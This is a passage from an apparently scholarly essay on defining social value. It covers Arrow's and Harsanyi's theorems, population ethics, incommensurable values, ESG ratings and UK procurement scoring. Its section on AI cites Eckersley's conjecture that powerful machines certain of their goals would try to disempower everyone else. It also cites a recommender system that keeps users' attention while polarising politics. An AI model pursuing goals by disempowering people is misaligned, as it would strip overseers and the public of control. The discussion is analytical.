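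In November 2024, Cervone's *Optimism Retro Funding* (2024) reported that Optimism had awarded over 50 million OP and planned to award another 800 million. Fourteen months later, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would stop for at least a year while the organisation concentrated on growth and business customers, and that Optimism might use the reserved tokens for something else. By August 2026 the programme had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5 per cent of its allocation, and Optimism expected to release no more before May 2027 (*Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook*, Optimism, 2026).

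The pause weakens the incentive, because a programmer who worked unpaid in 2025, expecting a later round to reward her, now has no date on which anyone will consider her work. It doesn't prove that the voters were bad at judging impact, since an organisation short of money might have stopped even an accurate scheme.

### Whether the past is easier to judge

Hindsight settles some questions. Before the fund pays for the mathematics, nobody knows whether the chance of a useful result is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. In fifty years people will probably know whether engineers use the theorem. It is also easier to count the people who used a library last year than to predict how many will use it next year. However, one reply to the Optimism Foundation's post listed several kinds of past impact that outsiders can't easily check, including website traffic and help given in private chat groups.

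But people can know what happened without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The New Economics Foundation blamed the financial crisis on a few thousand bankers after it had happened, and other people could accept every figure for lost output and still reject that conclusion. The rival estimates for research also rely on evidence about the past, and the largest is six times the smallest. In both cases the disagreement is about credit, and waiting longer would not necessarily reduce it. The disagreement might grow, because if a theorem matters after fifty years, many engineers will have used it by then and could claim a share of the credit.

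Optimism's experience doesn't properly test whether people agree more about past work than about future work. Its voters disagreed about past work, but they might have disagreed even more if they had been asked to judge the same projects in advance. A fair test would have the same people score projects before the work began and again several years later, and compare how closely they agreed each time. Agreement would probably improve for separate projects with visible users, and improve less where many people had contributed to one result.

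Paying for results also rewards luck. The lifeguard who watched over a quiet beach all summer would receive nothing, although the council was right to employ her. In principle, large enough rewards for the lifeguards who do save someone could make up for this, and investors could pay all of them a wage in the meantime in return for a share of the rewards. Optimism declined to count venture capital as profit for a similar reason. The mathematician could find a backer in the same way. But that backer would have to guess which theorems will turn out to be useful, as the trustees must now, and trust that the fund will still be paying when one does.

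## Combining the good of different people

Even if the trustees agree how much good each option would do for each person, in a unit they all accept, they still need a social welfare function to combine those amounts into one ranking of the options.

### Three rules, three winners

Three policies affect only Ann and Ben. The table shows each person's wellbeing under each policy and the policy's score under three common rules.

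| Policy | Ann | Ben | Sum | Worst-off person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| Z | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 | **27** |

A utilitarian adds the numbers and chooses X. Someone who follows the philosopher John Rawls and looks only at the worst-off person chooses Y. Someone who multiplies the numbers, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining, chooses Z. All three can agree on every fact about Ann and Ben and still choose differently.

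The rules belong to one family of formulas, which raise each person's wellbeing to the power 1 − γ, divide the result by 1 − γ and add up across people. γ (gamma) works for wellbeing as η did for income, so a higher γ gives relatively more weight to gains for people who are worse off. When γ is zero, the formula is the plain sum. As γ approaches 1, the ranking becomes that of the product, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches that of the worst-off rule. X wins if γ is below about 0.24, Z wins from there to about 1.25, and Y wins above that. Two trustees who chose 0.2 and 0.3 would therefore choose different policies, even though they would probably think they agreed.

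A sum of people's utilities can also hide a strong assumption, such as that each person's utility is proportional to what they consume. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that an economist who assumes this will maximise total consumption, however unequally people share it.

### Arrow's theorem

All three rules compare Ann's numbers with Ben's. Many economists in the first half of the twentieth century thought nobody could do this scientifically. Kenneth Arrow was one of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He asked what a society could do with only each person's ranking of the options.

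Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but the Marquis de Condorcet had found a problem with it in 1785. Suppose the fund has three trustees:

- Amy ranks the childminder first, the library second and the mathematics third.
- Bill ranks the library first, the mathematics second and the childminder third.
- Cara ranks the mathematics first, the childminder second and the library third.

Two of the three trustees prefer the childminder to the library, two prefer the library to the mathematics, and two prefer the mathematics to the childminder. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though each trustee's are consistent.

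Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
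4. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences society always follows whatever everyone else thinks.

The proof tracks which groups can force a choice. A group can force a choice between two options if society sides with it whenever its members agree and everyone else takes the opposite view. Suppose some group can force the childminder above the library. Let its members rank the childminder first, the library second and the mathematics third, while everyone else puts the library first. Society ranks the childminder above the library because the group can force that, and the library above the mathematics because everyone agrees. Society must therefore rank the childminder above the mathematics. The others could have ranked those two either way, so the group has settled that choice too. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.

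Suppose Amy and Bill together can force any choice, and the trustees vote as above. Amy and Bill both prefer the library to the mathematics, so society does too. If society also puts the childminder above the mathematics, it agrees with Amy against the other two. By the third condition it must do so whenever people divide in that way, so Amy can force this choice alone, and hence every choice. If society doesn't put the childminder above the mathematics, it must rank the library above the childminder, which only Bill wants, so by the same reasoning Bill can force every choice. Either way there is a dictator. In a larger society, we can start with everyone, who together can force any choice, and repeat the argument on smaller and smaller groups until one person is left.

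A rule can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Suppose five trustees award 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three rank the childminder first, the original library second and the duplicate library third. The other two rank the original first, the duplicate second and the childminder third. The original library wins with 7 points to the childminder's 6. Without the duplicate on the list, the childminder would beat the library by three votes to two. This system always gives a consistent ranking, but it breaks the third condition, so an applicant could win by persuading a friend to submit a proposal that no trustee ranks first.

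### Comparing one person with another

Rankings alone also leave out most of what the trustees would want to know about Ann and Ben. Ann prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and Ben has the opposite order. These rankings would stay the same if Ann's wellbeing were 5.2 under X, 5.1 under Z and 5 under Y. Choosing X over Y would then raise Ann's wellbeing by only 0.2 points and lower Ben's by 4, but Arrow's conditions would still require society to rank the policies exactly as before.

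Amartya Sen argued that a planner may use more information than people's rankings of the options, including welfare measures that can be compared between people. Adding up everyone's welfare then gives a complete and consistent ranking. This method respects unanimous preferences, judges two options only on people's wellbeing under those two, and has no dictator. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award credits him with showing how different assumptions about comparability affect whether such a rule exists. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

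Each rule needs a different kind of comparison. The trustees must compare levels of wellbeing to find the worst-off person, but they need only compare gains and losses to use the sum. They can use the product only if the scale has a natural zero, because adding 20 points to every number in the table would change the product's top-ranked option from Z to X. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues more generally that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

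It is harder to say where the comparisons come from. Comparing survey answers requires people to use the scale in the same way, which they do only roughly. A trustee could imagine living Ann's life and then Ben's, with their tastes as well as their circumstances, but two trustees might imagine them differently. Another method scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. On that scale X and Y each total 1 and Z totals about 1.07, so Z wins. But this method treats Ann and Ben as having equally much at stake, and adding a fourth policy that is dreadful for one of them could change the result by stretching that person's scale.

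Rough comparisons can be enough. If one of Ben's points is worth k of Ann's, the sum is highest for X when k is below 1.5, for Z when it is between 1.5 and 2, and for Y when it is above 2. A trustee who is sure only that k lies between 0.7 and 1.4 can still choose X. We can also tell without a theory of comparison that the woman with a sick baby and a broken boiler had more to gain from the plumber than the man with the fountain.

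### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 John Harsanyi offered a reason to prefer the sum to its rivals. His aggregation theorem, which Greaves sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, for a fixed group of people. It has three conditions:

1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.
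2. What is good overall follows the same theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

"Utility" here has a technical meaning due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We can set the utility of Ann's worst outcome at 0 and of her best at 1. If a third outcome is exactly as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

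Harsanyi proved that any overall ranking that meets the three conditions must come from adding up people's utilities, each on a suitable scale. To see why, suppose it would be equally good overall for Ann to have a utility of 10 and Ben 0, or the other way round. Tossing a coin between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 5, so for each of them the toss is as good as having 5 for certain. The third condition implies that the toss is also as good overall as both of them having 5 for certain. The second implies that the toss is as good overall as either unequal outcome. So a 10 and a 0 are as good as two 5s, and equality has no value of its own.

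People who care about equality can therefore reject one of the conditions. They may say that two 5s are better than the toss, because the toss is certain to leave somebody with nothing. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair toss can be better than giving the prize to Ann. The second condition rules this out if giving it to Ben would be equally good. Greaves also reports an objection to the third condition when people judge gambles by their own beliefs. Society may have to defer to their tastes, but not to their factual mistakes.

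Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Even if Harsanyi is right to add up utilities, his theorem doesn't show that utilities measure wellbeing. Suppose the numbers for X, Y and Z are amounts of wellbeing and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, so that a coin toss between 16 and 0 is only as good for Ann as 4 for certain. By the theorem, the trustees should then add the square roots, which gives about 4.46 for X, 4.47 for Y and 4.73 for Z. They would choose Z, even though X has the most total wellbeing.

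Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She replies that the objection assumes "wellbeing" already referred to one definite quantity, and she doubts that it did. She imagines people moving cubic packages through doorways of different sizes. They know which packages are bigger, but they can't say whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they choose whether the phrase refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. In the same way, earlier utilitarians could say which lives went better, but may not have meant anything definite by saying that one improvement was twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi gave "wellbeing" a precise meaning and then proved that overall good is a sum of people's wellbeing in that sense.

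This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but the trustees still have to choose a scale. One trustee could add up life satisfaction scores from a survey and another could add up Harsanyi's utilities. Both could call the result total wellbeing, but they might fund different applications. Greaves also accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum. Each person's utility scale comes from their preferences between gambles affecting their own life, so it contains no comparison with anyone else, and the trustees must still find k themselves.

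### Weights for fairness

Someone who thinks the sum leaves out fairness might try to put it into the weights. Saez and Stantcheva (2016) propose this for income tax in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*. They give each person a weight for how much an extra dollar in that person's hands matters, rather than starting from a social welfare function. A small reform is an improvement if its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. The weights can reflect anything society thinks relevant. A libertarian, for example, could give more weight to people who have already paid more tax.

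Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that such weights can rank policies in a circle. He imagines a country with equal numbers of people on the East Coast, on the West Coast and in the interior. Scaled up into dollars, his example compares two policies:

| | East Coast | Interior | West Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Earn $100,000, pay $50,000 | Earn nothing, pay nothing | Pay $25,000 |
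| Second policy | Earn nothing, pay nothing | Earn $100,000, pay $50,000 | Pay $25,000 |

Earning $100,000 takes effort that people would pay $50,000 to avoid, so those who earn it and pay the tax are as well off as those who do neither. The two policies raise the same revenue and are equally good for everyone, so they rank equally under the weights.

A small transfer from each person on the East Coast to each person on the West Coast now leads to a contradiction. Under the first policy, the libertarian weights make the transfer a loss, because people on the East Coast have paid more tax. Under the second, they make it a gain, because people on the East Coast have paid nothing. The two policies ranked equal before the transfer, so the second with the transfer must be better than the first with the transfer. But the two should still rank equal, because they are still equally good for everyone.

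Sher proves that, in his model, a circle like this is possible unless each person's weight depends only on how well off they are, after allowing for the effort of earning. The weights may still differ between kinds of people. But weights of this sort could have come from an ordinary sum, so the method fails in the cases where it was meant to improve on such a sum. In the abstract of the published version, Sher (2024) concludes that, in general, economists can't represent broader values just by modifying the weights.

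A definition can still take fairness into account. Sher sketches an alternative that trades off people's rights against the satisfaction of their preferences and never ranks outcomes in a cycle. But it can reject a change that everyone would prefer. A trustee who thinks fairness matters in itself should probably accept this drawback, because otherwise two outcomes that are equally good for everyone must be equally good overall, however unfair one of them is.

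### Populations of different sizes

In the cases so far, the same people exist whatever anyone chooses. But policies on housing, health or the climate also affect how many people will ever live. Ten billion people at a wellbeing of 90 have a total of 900 billion. Ten trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the sum ranks them higher. Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that, for any very happy population, a much larger one with lives at that low level would be better.

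Averaging avoids this but leads to something worse. If there are 1,000 people at 90, adding another 1,000 at 80 would lower the average to 85, while adding ten people who are tortured all their lives, at −100, would lower it only to about 88. So, judged by the average, it is better to create the ten tortured people than the thousand happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the "sadistic conclusion".

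In 2000 Arrhenius proved that every complete and consistent ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. The repugnant and sadistic conclusions are two of them. Peter Eckersley describes the other four informally in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*:

- For any population in which everyone is equally happy, there is a better one of the same size that is less happy in total and less equal.
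- One population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Adding a group of people can be bad when it would have been better to add a larger and worse-off group.
- No number of excellent new lives could make up for one person's life falling from barely worth living to slightly worse than that.

A later theorem by Arrhenius leads to the repugnant conclusion in three steps, without adding up people's wellbeing. The argument starts with a million people, each with a wellbeing level of 90.

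1. Raise all of them to 91 and add 99 million people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Put all 100 million people at 2 instead. One person in a hundred loses a great deal and the rest gain, and everyone is now equal. Someone who cares at all about equality should say this is no worse, provided the group that gains is large enough. If 99 million is too few, use more.
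3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly better.

So 100 million people at 3 are better than a million at 90. The same argument works for other starting sizes and levels, so for any very happy population, an enormous one with poor lives can be better.

Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept this conclusion. Others reject the first step because they doubt that a life barely worth living is worth adding. John Broome suggests that adding a life within some vague range of wellbeing makes the world neither definitely better nor definitely worse. If so, there is no clear answer to whether the first step makes the world better.

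### What the theorems rule out

Each of these theorems shows that no definition of social value has every property on a particular list, not that social value has no definition. The total ranks all finite populations completely and consistently, and someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can use it. The average also gives a consistent ranking, but it implies the sadistic conclusion. Arrow's theorem excludes rules that use only people's rankings and meet his four conditions. It doesn't exclude the points system, which breaks the third condition, or the sum, which uses more than rankings.

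The theorems do show that some considered judgements contradict one another. Most people find each of the three steps above reasonable and the result unacceptable, so no consistent definition can match all their judgements. That is a serious problem for the test of agreement, but a trustee who holds all those judgements faces the same contradiction without a definition.

How much the population theorems matter depends on how much the options affect the number of people born. The fund can ignore them because its three applications will hardly change that number, but an optimiser that could reshape a country over several centuries would have to account for them.

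### Whether a machine should have a fixed utility function

Eckersley goes further and argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a complete and certain ranking of outcomes. He applies the same argument to rigidly rule-bound bureaucracies. He thinks learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because a learned ranking that is complete and consistent must still break one of the conditions.

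He proposes two kinds of uncertainty instead. In the first, the machine has a partial ranking, which must leave at least two of the conflicting judgements open. If the ranking includes all three steps above, it already puts the 100 million people at 3 above the million at 90, so that comparison can't be left open on its own.

In the second, the machine gives each judgement a probability of being right. The three steps and the denial of their conclusion make four judgements, and any complete and consistent ranking must contradict at least one of them. Their probabilities of being wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, that minimum is 1/(n + 1).

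The mathematics is sound, but the recommendation needs further argument. A machine could accept the least bad of Arrhenius's consequences. Eckersley replies that this would be irresponsible at present because people disagree so much about which consequence to accept. That is a reasonable political objection, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it would no longer apply if people came to agree.

Uncertainty also doesn't settle what the machine should do. If it weights the value each theory gives an outcome by that theory's probability, and maximises the total, it has a single utility function again. Eckersley recognises this, and suggests choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a person when no option is clearly best. He admits that no way of handling undecided cases is ideal.

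A partial ranking can lead to the outcome it was meant to avoid. Suppose the machine treats the million people at 90 as neither better nor worse than any of the later populations, and may move between options it can't rank. It can then take the first step because it can't rank the two populations, the second because the result is no worse, and the third because the result is better. It ends with 100 million people at 3, though it never ranked them above the million at 90. To avoid this, it would have to remember where it started or ask before each move between options it can't rank.

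Eckersley also suspects that powerful machines that are certain of their open-ended goals would nearly always try to disempower everyone else, and that machines uncertain of their goals mostly would not. He offers both claims only as conjectures. His best argument is the more modest one that a machine should stop and ask about choices that deeply divide people.

### Ranking only what people agree on

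Korinek and Balwit draw on Arrow to arrive at a partial ranking. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, an operator keeps running a recommendation system that holds users' attention, even though it makes politics more polarised, so the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

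Ideally, a socially aligned system would follow a complete ranking of society's preferences. Korinek and Balwit think Arrow's theorem makes that impossible in general, so they ask only that the system never contradict the comparisons on which society broadly agrees. If people agree that A is better than B and C but not on how to rank B and C, the system must not choose B or C when A is available. Where people disagree, society may leave operators free to choose, as it does with the design of new products, or it may need political institutions to decide. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less.

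To fill some of the gaps, they suggest accepting near-universal agreement where there is no unanimity. That is sensible for a short list of options but risky for a long one. Amy, Bill and Cara's votes formed a circle of three options, with two-thirds support for each step. With 100 people and 100 options, the same pattern can give each step 99 per cent support. Only unanimity is safe however many options an optimiser considers, and it can't rank X, Y and Z, because Ann and Ben disagree about every pair.

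The trustees could settle a few more comparisons by looking for agreement between rules as well as between people. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule rank X, Y and Z differently. But all three rank Z, which gives Ann 9 and Ben 3, above a policy that gives them 10 and 1, even though Ann would prefer the other policy.

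## Weighing different kinds of value against each other

A social welfare function combines the good of different people, but it represents each person's good as a single number. Some trustees may also value knowledge, beauty, fairness or nature for their own sake. They must then combine several kinds of good, and may doubt that any one scale can measure them all. They may not be able to say, for example, how much wellbeing a theorem is worth if nobody ever uses it.

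Values with no common scale are incommensurable. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things without a common unit can sometimes be compared. A cure for malaria is better than a slightly prettier bus shelter, though nobody can say how many times better. But if some values have no exchange rate with money, cost–benefit analysis can't measure them accurately. Aristotle doubted that very different goods could share a unit, but Chang notes that he thought money might measure them well enough for practical purposes.

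### Two careers

According to a well-known argument, some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

1. Neither career seems better than the other.
2. The law firm adds £500 a year to its offer, which makes the legal career slightly better than it was.
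3. The improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

If the two original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would also have been better than the other. When two bags of rice balance exactly, one more grain tips the scale. Adding £500 to one career did not make it better than the other, so the two were not equally good.

This is a problem for any single score. Suppose the legal career scores 70. The musical career must also score 70, since a higher or lower number would make one of them better. But if the pay rise takes the legal career to 70.1, it beats the musical one, which contradicts the third step. The trustees may face the same problem if neither the childminder nor the mathematician seems better and adding a £50 box of toys for the children wouldn't change that.

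### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

One explanation is that the careers do have exact values, but the person choosing doesn't know them. If law is worth 70 and music 73, a small pay rise for law won't change the order, and somebody who doesn't know these values will judge just as Raz's example describes. Kangyu Wang (2025) rejects this explanation in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would help the war and how much his mother would suffer. A defender of the explanation can reply that the student still wouldn't have known what those consequences were worth. This reply is hard to refute, but it doesn't help the trustees much unless somebody can say what evidence would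 reveal the values.

Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count their hairs. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than, worse than or as good as the musical one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that Raz's kind of example can't distinguish this from a true failure of comparison. John Broome went further, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for such failures. His argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on it.

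Raz thought the careers were incomparable, meaning that nothing positive can be said about how they rank against each other. Chang disagrees. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". It typically holds between options that are very different in kind but broadly similar in value.

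Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks one small difference of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on back to Michelangelo.

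Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being one. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague in this way. The objection seems serious, but it only undermines her argument and doesn't show that the careers are incomparable.

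The trustees don't need to settle this dispute to see how much depends on it.

| Explanation | How the two careers compare | What follows for a single score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | A correct score exists, and the task is to find it |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better, or whether they are equal | Several scores are acceptable, and somebody can pick one |
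| Incomparability | They don't compare | Any score invents a ranking |
| Parity | They are on a par | Any score leaves out a real relation between them |

### How weights decide a ranking

Organisations often score each kind of value separately and then take a weighted average. Suppose the trustees score the three applications out of 10 for wellbeing and for knowledge.

| | Wellbeing | Knowledge | Score at 55:45 | Score at 60:40 |
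|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childminder | 8 | 1 | 4.85 | **5.20** |
| Library | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mathematician | 2 | 9 | **5.15** | 4.80 |

Changing the weights on knowledge and wellbeing from 60:40 to 55:45 reverses the whole ranking. It is hard to see how a trustee could prove that the first split is right and the second is wrong.

Many machines already choose this way. Wang describes how a self-driving car picks its path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered view about how to share out risk. This method can never identify a choice as hard, because a single score always produces a winner or a tie.

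A common alternative is to keep every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Economists call these options Pareto optimal. All three applications would pass this test, but it can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Wang points out that it can't choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because having the cake is better in one respect.

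Wang suggests giving the machine several acceptable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. If the fund used both sets in the table, choosing between the childminder and the mathematician would be a hard choice. A small improvement wouldn't change that. Raising the childminder's mark for wellbeing from 8 to 8.2 would bring her totals to 4.96 and 5.32, so she would still lose to the mathematician on the first weighting and win on the second. She would need a mark above about 8.5 to win on both.

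This matches Raz's example well, but somebody still has to choose the range of weights and explain why 55:45 is acceptable but 54:46 isn't. Giving each application a range of scores instead wouldn't help. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that ranges of value can't represent parity. One difficulty is that if the original legal career scores between 60 and 80 and the improved one between 60.1 and 80.1, the ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't show that the pay rise was an improvement.

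### Machines that stop and ask

Chang thinks that AI systems, like most theories of choice, treat values as if they were lengths or weights. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that "better", "worse" and "equal" may be enough for physical quantities but not for values. As a remedy, Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes building machines that recognise hard choices. She says a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options are incomparable or if the question is vague, but should not if the options are on a par.

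The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this might work in recruitment. The program ranks candidates where it can and flags hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee then decides which qualities matter most in that case, and its decision changes how the program evaluates later candidates. Chang's team is working on simplified "toy" versions in a one-year project.

On Chang's theory, the committee creates a reason to choose one candidate by committing itself to that candidate, rather than discovering that the candidate was better all along. Such commitments could also prevent the gradual slide into worse outcomes that a partial ranking allows. Someone who has committed herself to music has a reason to refuse a slightly worse legal job. Otherwise, she might take that job and later swap it for a slightly worse musical career than the one she started with. Broome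 thinks she can refuse without any new reason, because in choosing music over law she also chose it over every worse legal career. On his view, she may change her mind only if she disowns her earlier decision.

If Chang is right, a definition of social value written in advance can't be complete, because some of the reasons for choosing an option don't exist until somebody commits to it. This is easier to accept for careers than for grants, because the clarinettist is committing her own life. If the trustees commit themselves to knowledge, it isn't obvious why that should make the theorem a better use of the money from the point of view of the five children who lose their childminder.

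Wang has more practical objections. People have relied for decades on ordinary computer programs that never report a hard choice, and a car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous. He also thinks it is fine to toss a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's method seems best suited to decisions like hiring, which are fairly rare and leave time for discussion.

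*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies her ideas to choices that affect many people. Its main example is Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs, 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a serious use. Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by "safe": Amazon was thinking of customers who use the product as agreed, and the ACLU of anyone the police might wrongly identify.

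Dobbe and colleagues describe three usual responses to this sort of vagueness, which match the first three explanations in the table of careers. Developers can assume that a correct ranking of the values exists, accept that the relation between them is fuzzy, or treat them as incomparable. Dobbe and colleagues prefer to start from Chang's idea that people can compare very different values in a particular context, even without a common measure. They want the people affected to be able to object while a system is being designed, trained and used, and developers to revise the system's limits in response.

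This is a good way to find out which values a design has ignored. It is less clear how the process would end, since the campaigners and Amazon could both keep objecting indefinitely, and somebody would still have to set the threshold. Dobbe and colleagues also use "vagueness" for all these problems, whereas Chang argues that parity is different from vagueness. This matters in practice because a vague term can be settled by stipulation but, in her view, a hard choice can't.

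### Six ratings of the same firms

Agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record have to combine many kinds of value in one score. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By contrast, ratings from the leading credit rating agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

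Berg and his colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

Weights matter more to the trustees than this suggests, because an agency that leaves lobbying out has in effect given it a weight of zero. Some of the disagreement about scope is therefore also about weights. Measurement still accounts for the largest share of the disagreement, partly because an agency with a good opinion of a firm overall tended to mark it well in every category. Even if all six agencies agreed how much labour practices matter, they would often disagree about which firms treat their workers well.

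### Scoring government contracts

Since 2013, the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 has required public bodies in England, and some in Wales, to consider, before buying services above a certain size, how the contract might improve the economic, social and environmental wellbeing of their area. The Act sets no weights for these three kinds of wellbeing and doesn't require public bodies to choose the bid with the most social value.

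Central government has gone further, requiring since January 2021 that social value count for at least 10 per cent of the total score in its larger contracts. The current Social Value Model, compulsory for new procurements since October 2025, keeps that minimum and bases its criteria on the government's missions, such as economic growth and clean energy. A department picks the criteria that suit the contract, then marks the quality of each bidder's proposals.

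The effect of the minimum weight for social value depends on how the department scores the other criteria. Suppose price is worth 50 points, quality 40 and social value 10. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid gets all 50 points for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 25.

| | Price | Points for price | Quality | Social value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | £1,000,000 | 50 | 32 | 5 | **87** |
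| Bid B | £1,100,000 | 45.5 | 32 | 9 | 86.5 |

Bid A wins. Now a third firm submits a low-quality bid of £800,000, which gets 50 points for price, 16 for quality and none for social value. It loses with 66 points, but because it is the cheapest bid, A's points for price fall to 40 and B's to 36.4. A's total is now 77 and B's is 77.4, so B wins, although neither bid has changed. The losing bid has led the department to treat four points of social value as worth an extra £100,000, which it didn't before.

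Because marks depend on proposals, bidders also have a reason to promise a great deal and to hire somebody who writes well. Pellizzari (2023), in *The sociology of value creation*, studied impact bonds in France, Colombia and Chile. These bonds link payment to results, so providers must deliver as well as promise. Some providers selected the people most likely to reach the targets and excluded those with more complex needs. A contractor that has promised to hire 20 unemployed people could similarly choose those who were about to find work anyway.

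### The case for one scale

The department could make its decisions consistent by fixing a price for each point of social value in advance. At any price above £25,000 a point, B wins with or without the third bid. Supporters of a single scale would say that the department is setting a price anyway, and that declining to name it only makes the trade-off harder to see. Paying £100,000 more for B implies that the extra social value is worth at least that much, and refusing implies that it is worth no more.

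Economists have a more general version of this argument. If a shopper's preferences between bundles of apples and oranges are complete and consistent, we can assign numbers to any finite set of bundles so that their order matches her ranking. She needn't think in numbers or believe that apples and oranges are alike.

Hidden trade-offs can also be very wasteful. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States, not all of them in use. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved, but some measures saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. Tengs and John Graham later estimated that the money already going to 185 such measures could have saved about twice as many lives if it had been spent differently. This is a strong argument for a common scale when the benefits are all of one kind.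 It is weaker for the childminder and the mathematician, because we can't measure how much value the fund would lose by choosing the wrong one until we agree how to compare them.

To take weights from past choices, the trustees would also need the trade-offs implied by those choices to be stable. An experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988) suggests they often aren't. People read about two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the more expensive programme. It saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so their choice implies that saving a life is worth at least $614,000. Other people saw the same figures without the $55 million, and had to fill in the cost that would make the programmes equally attractive. Nearly all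 of them gave less than $55 million, which implies that saving a life is worth less than $614,000.

Choices are also ambiguous. Wang notes that somebody who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking about it. A program that learned weights from their bookings would treat all three cases the same way.

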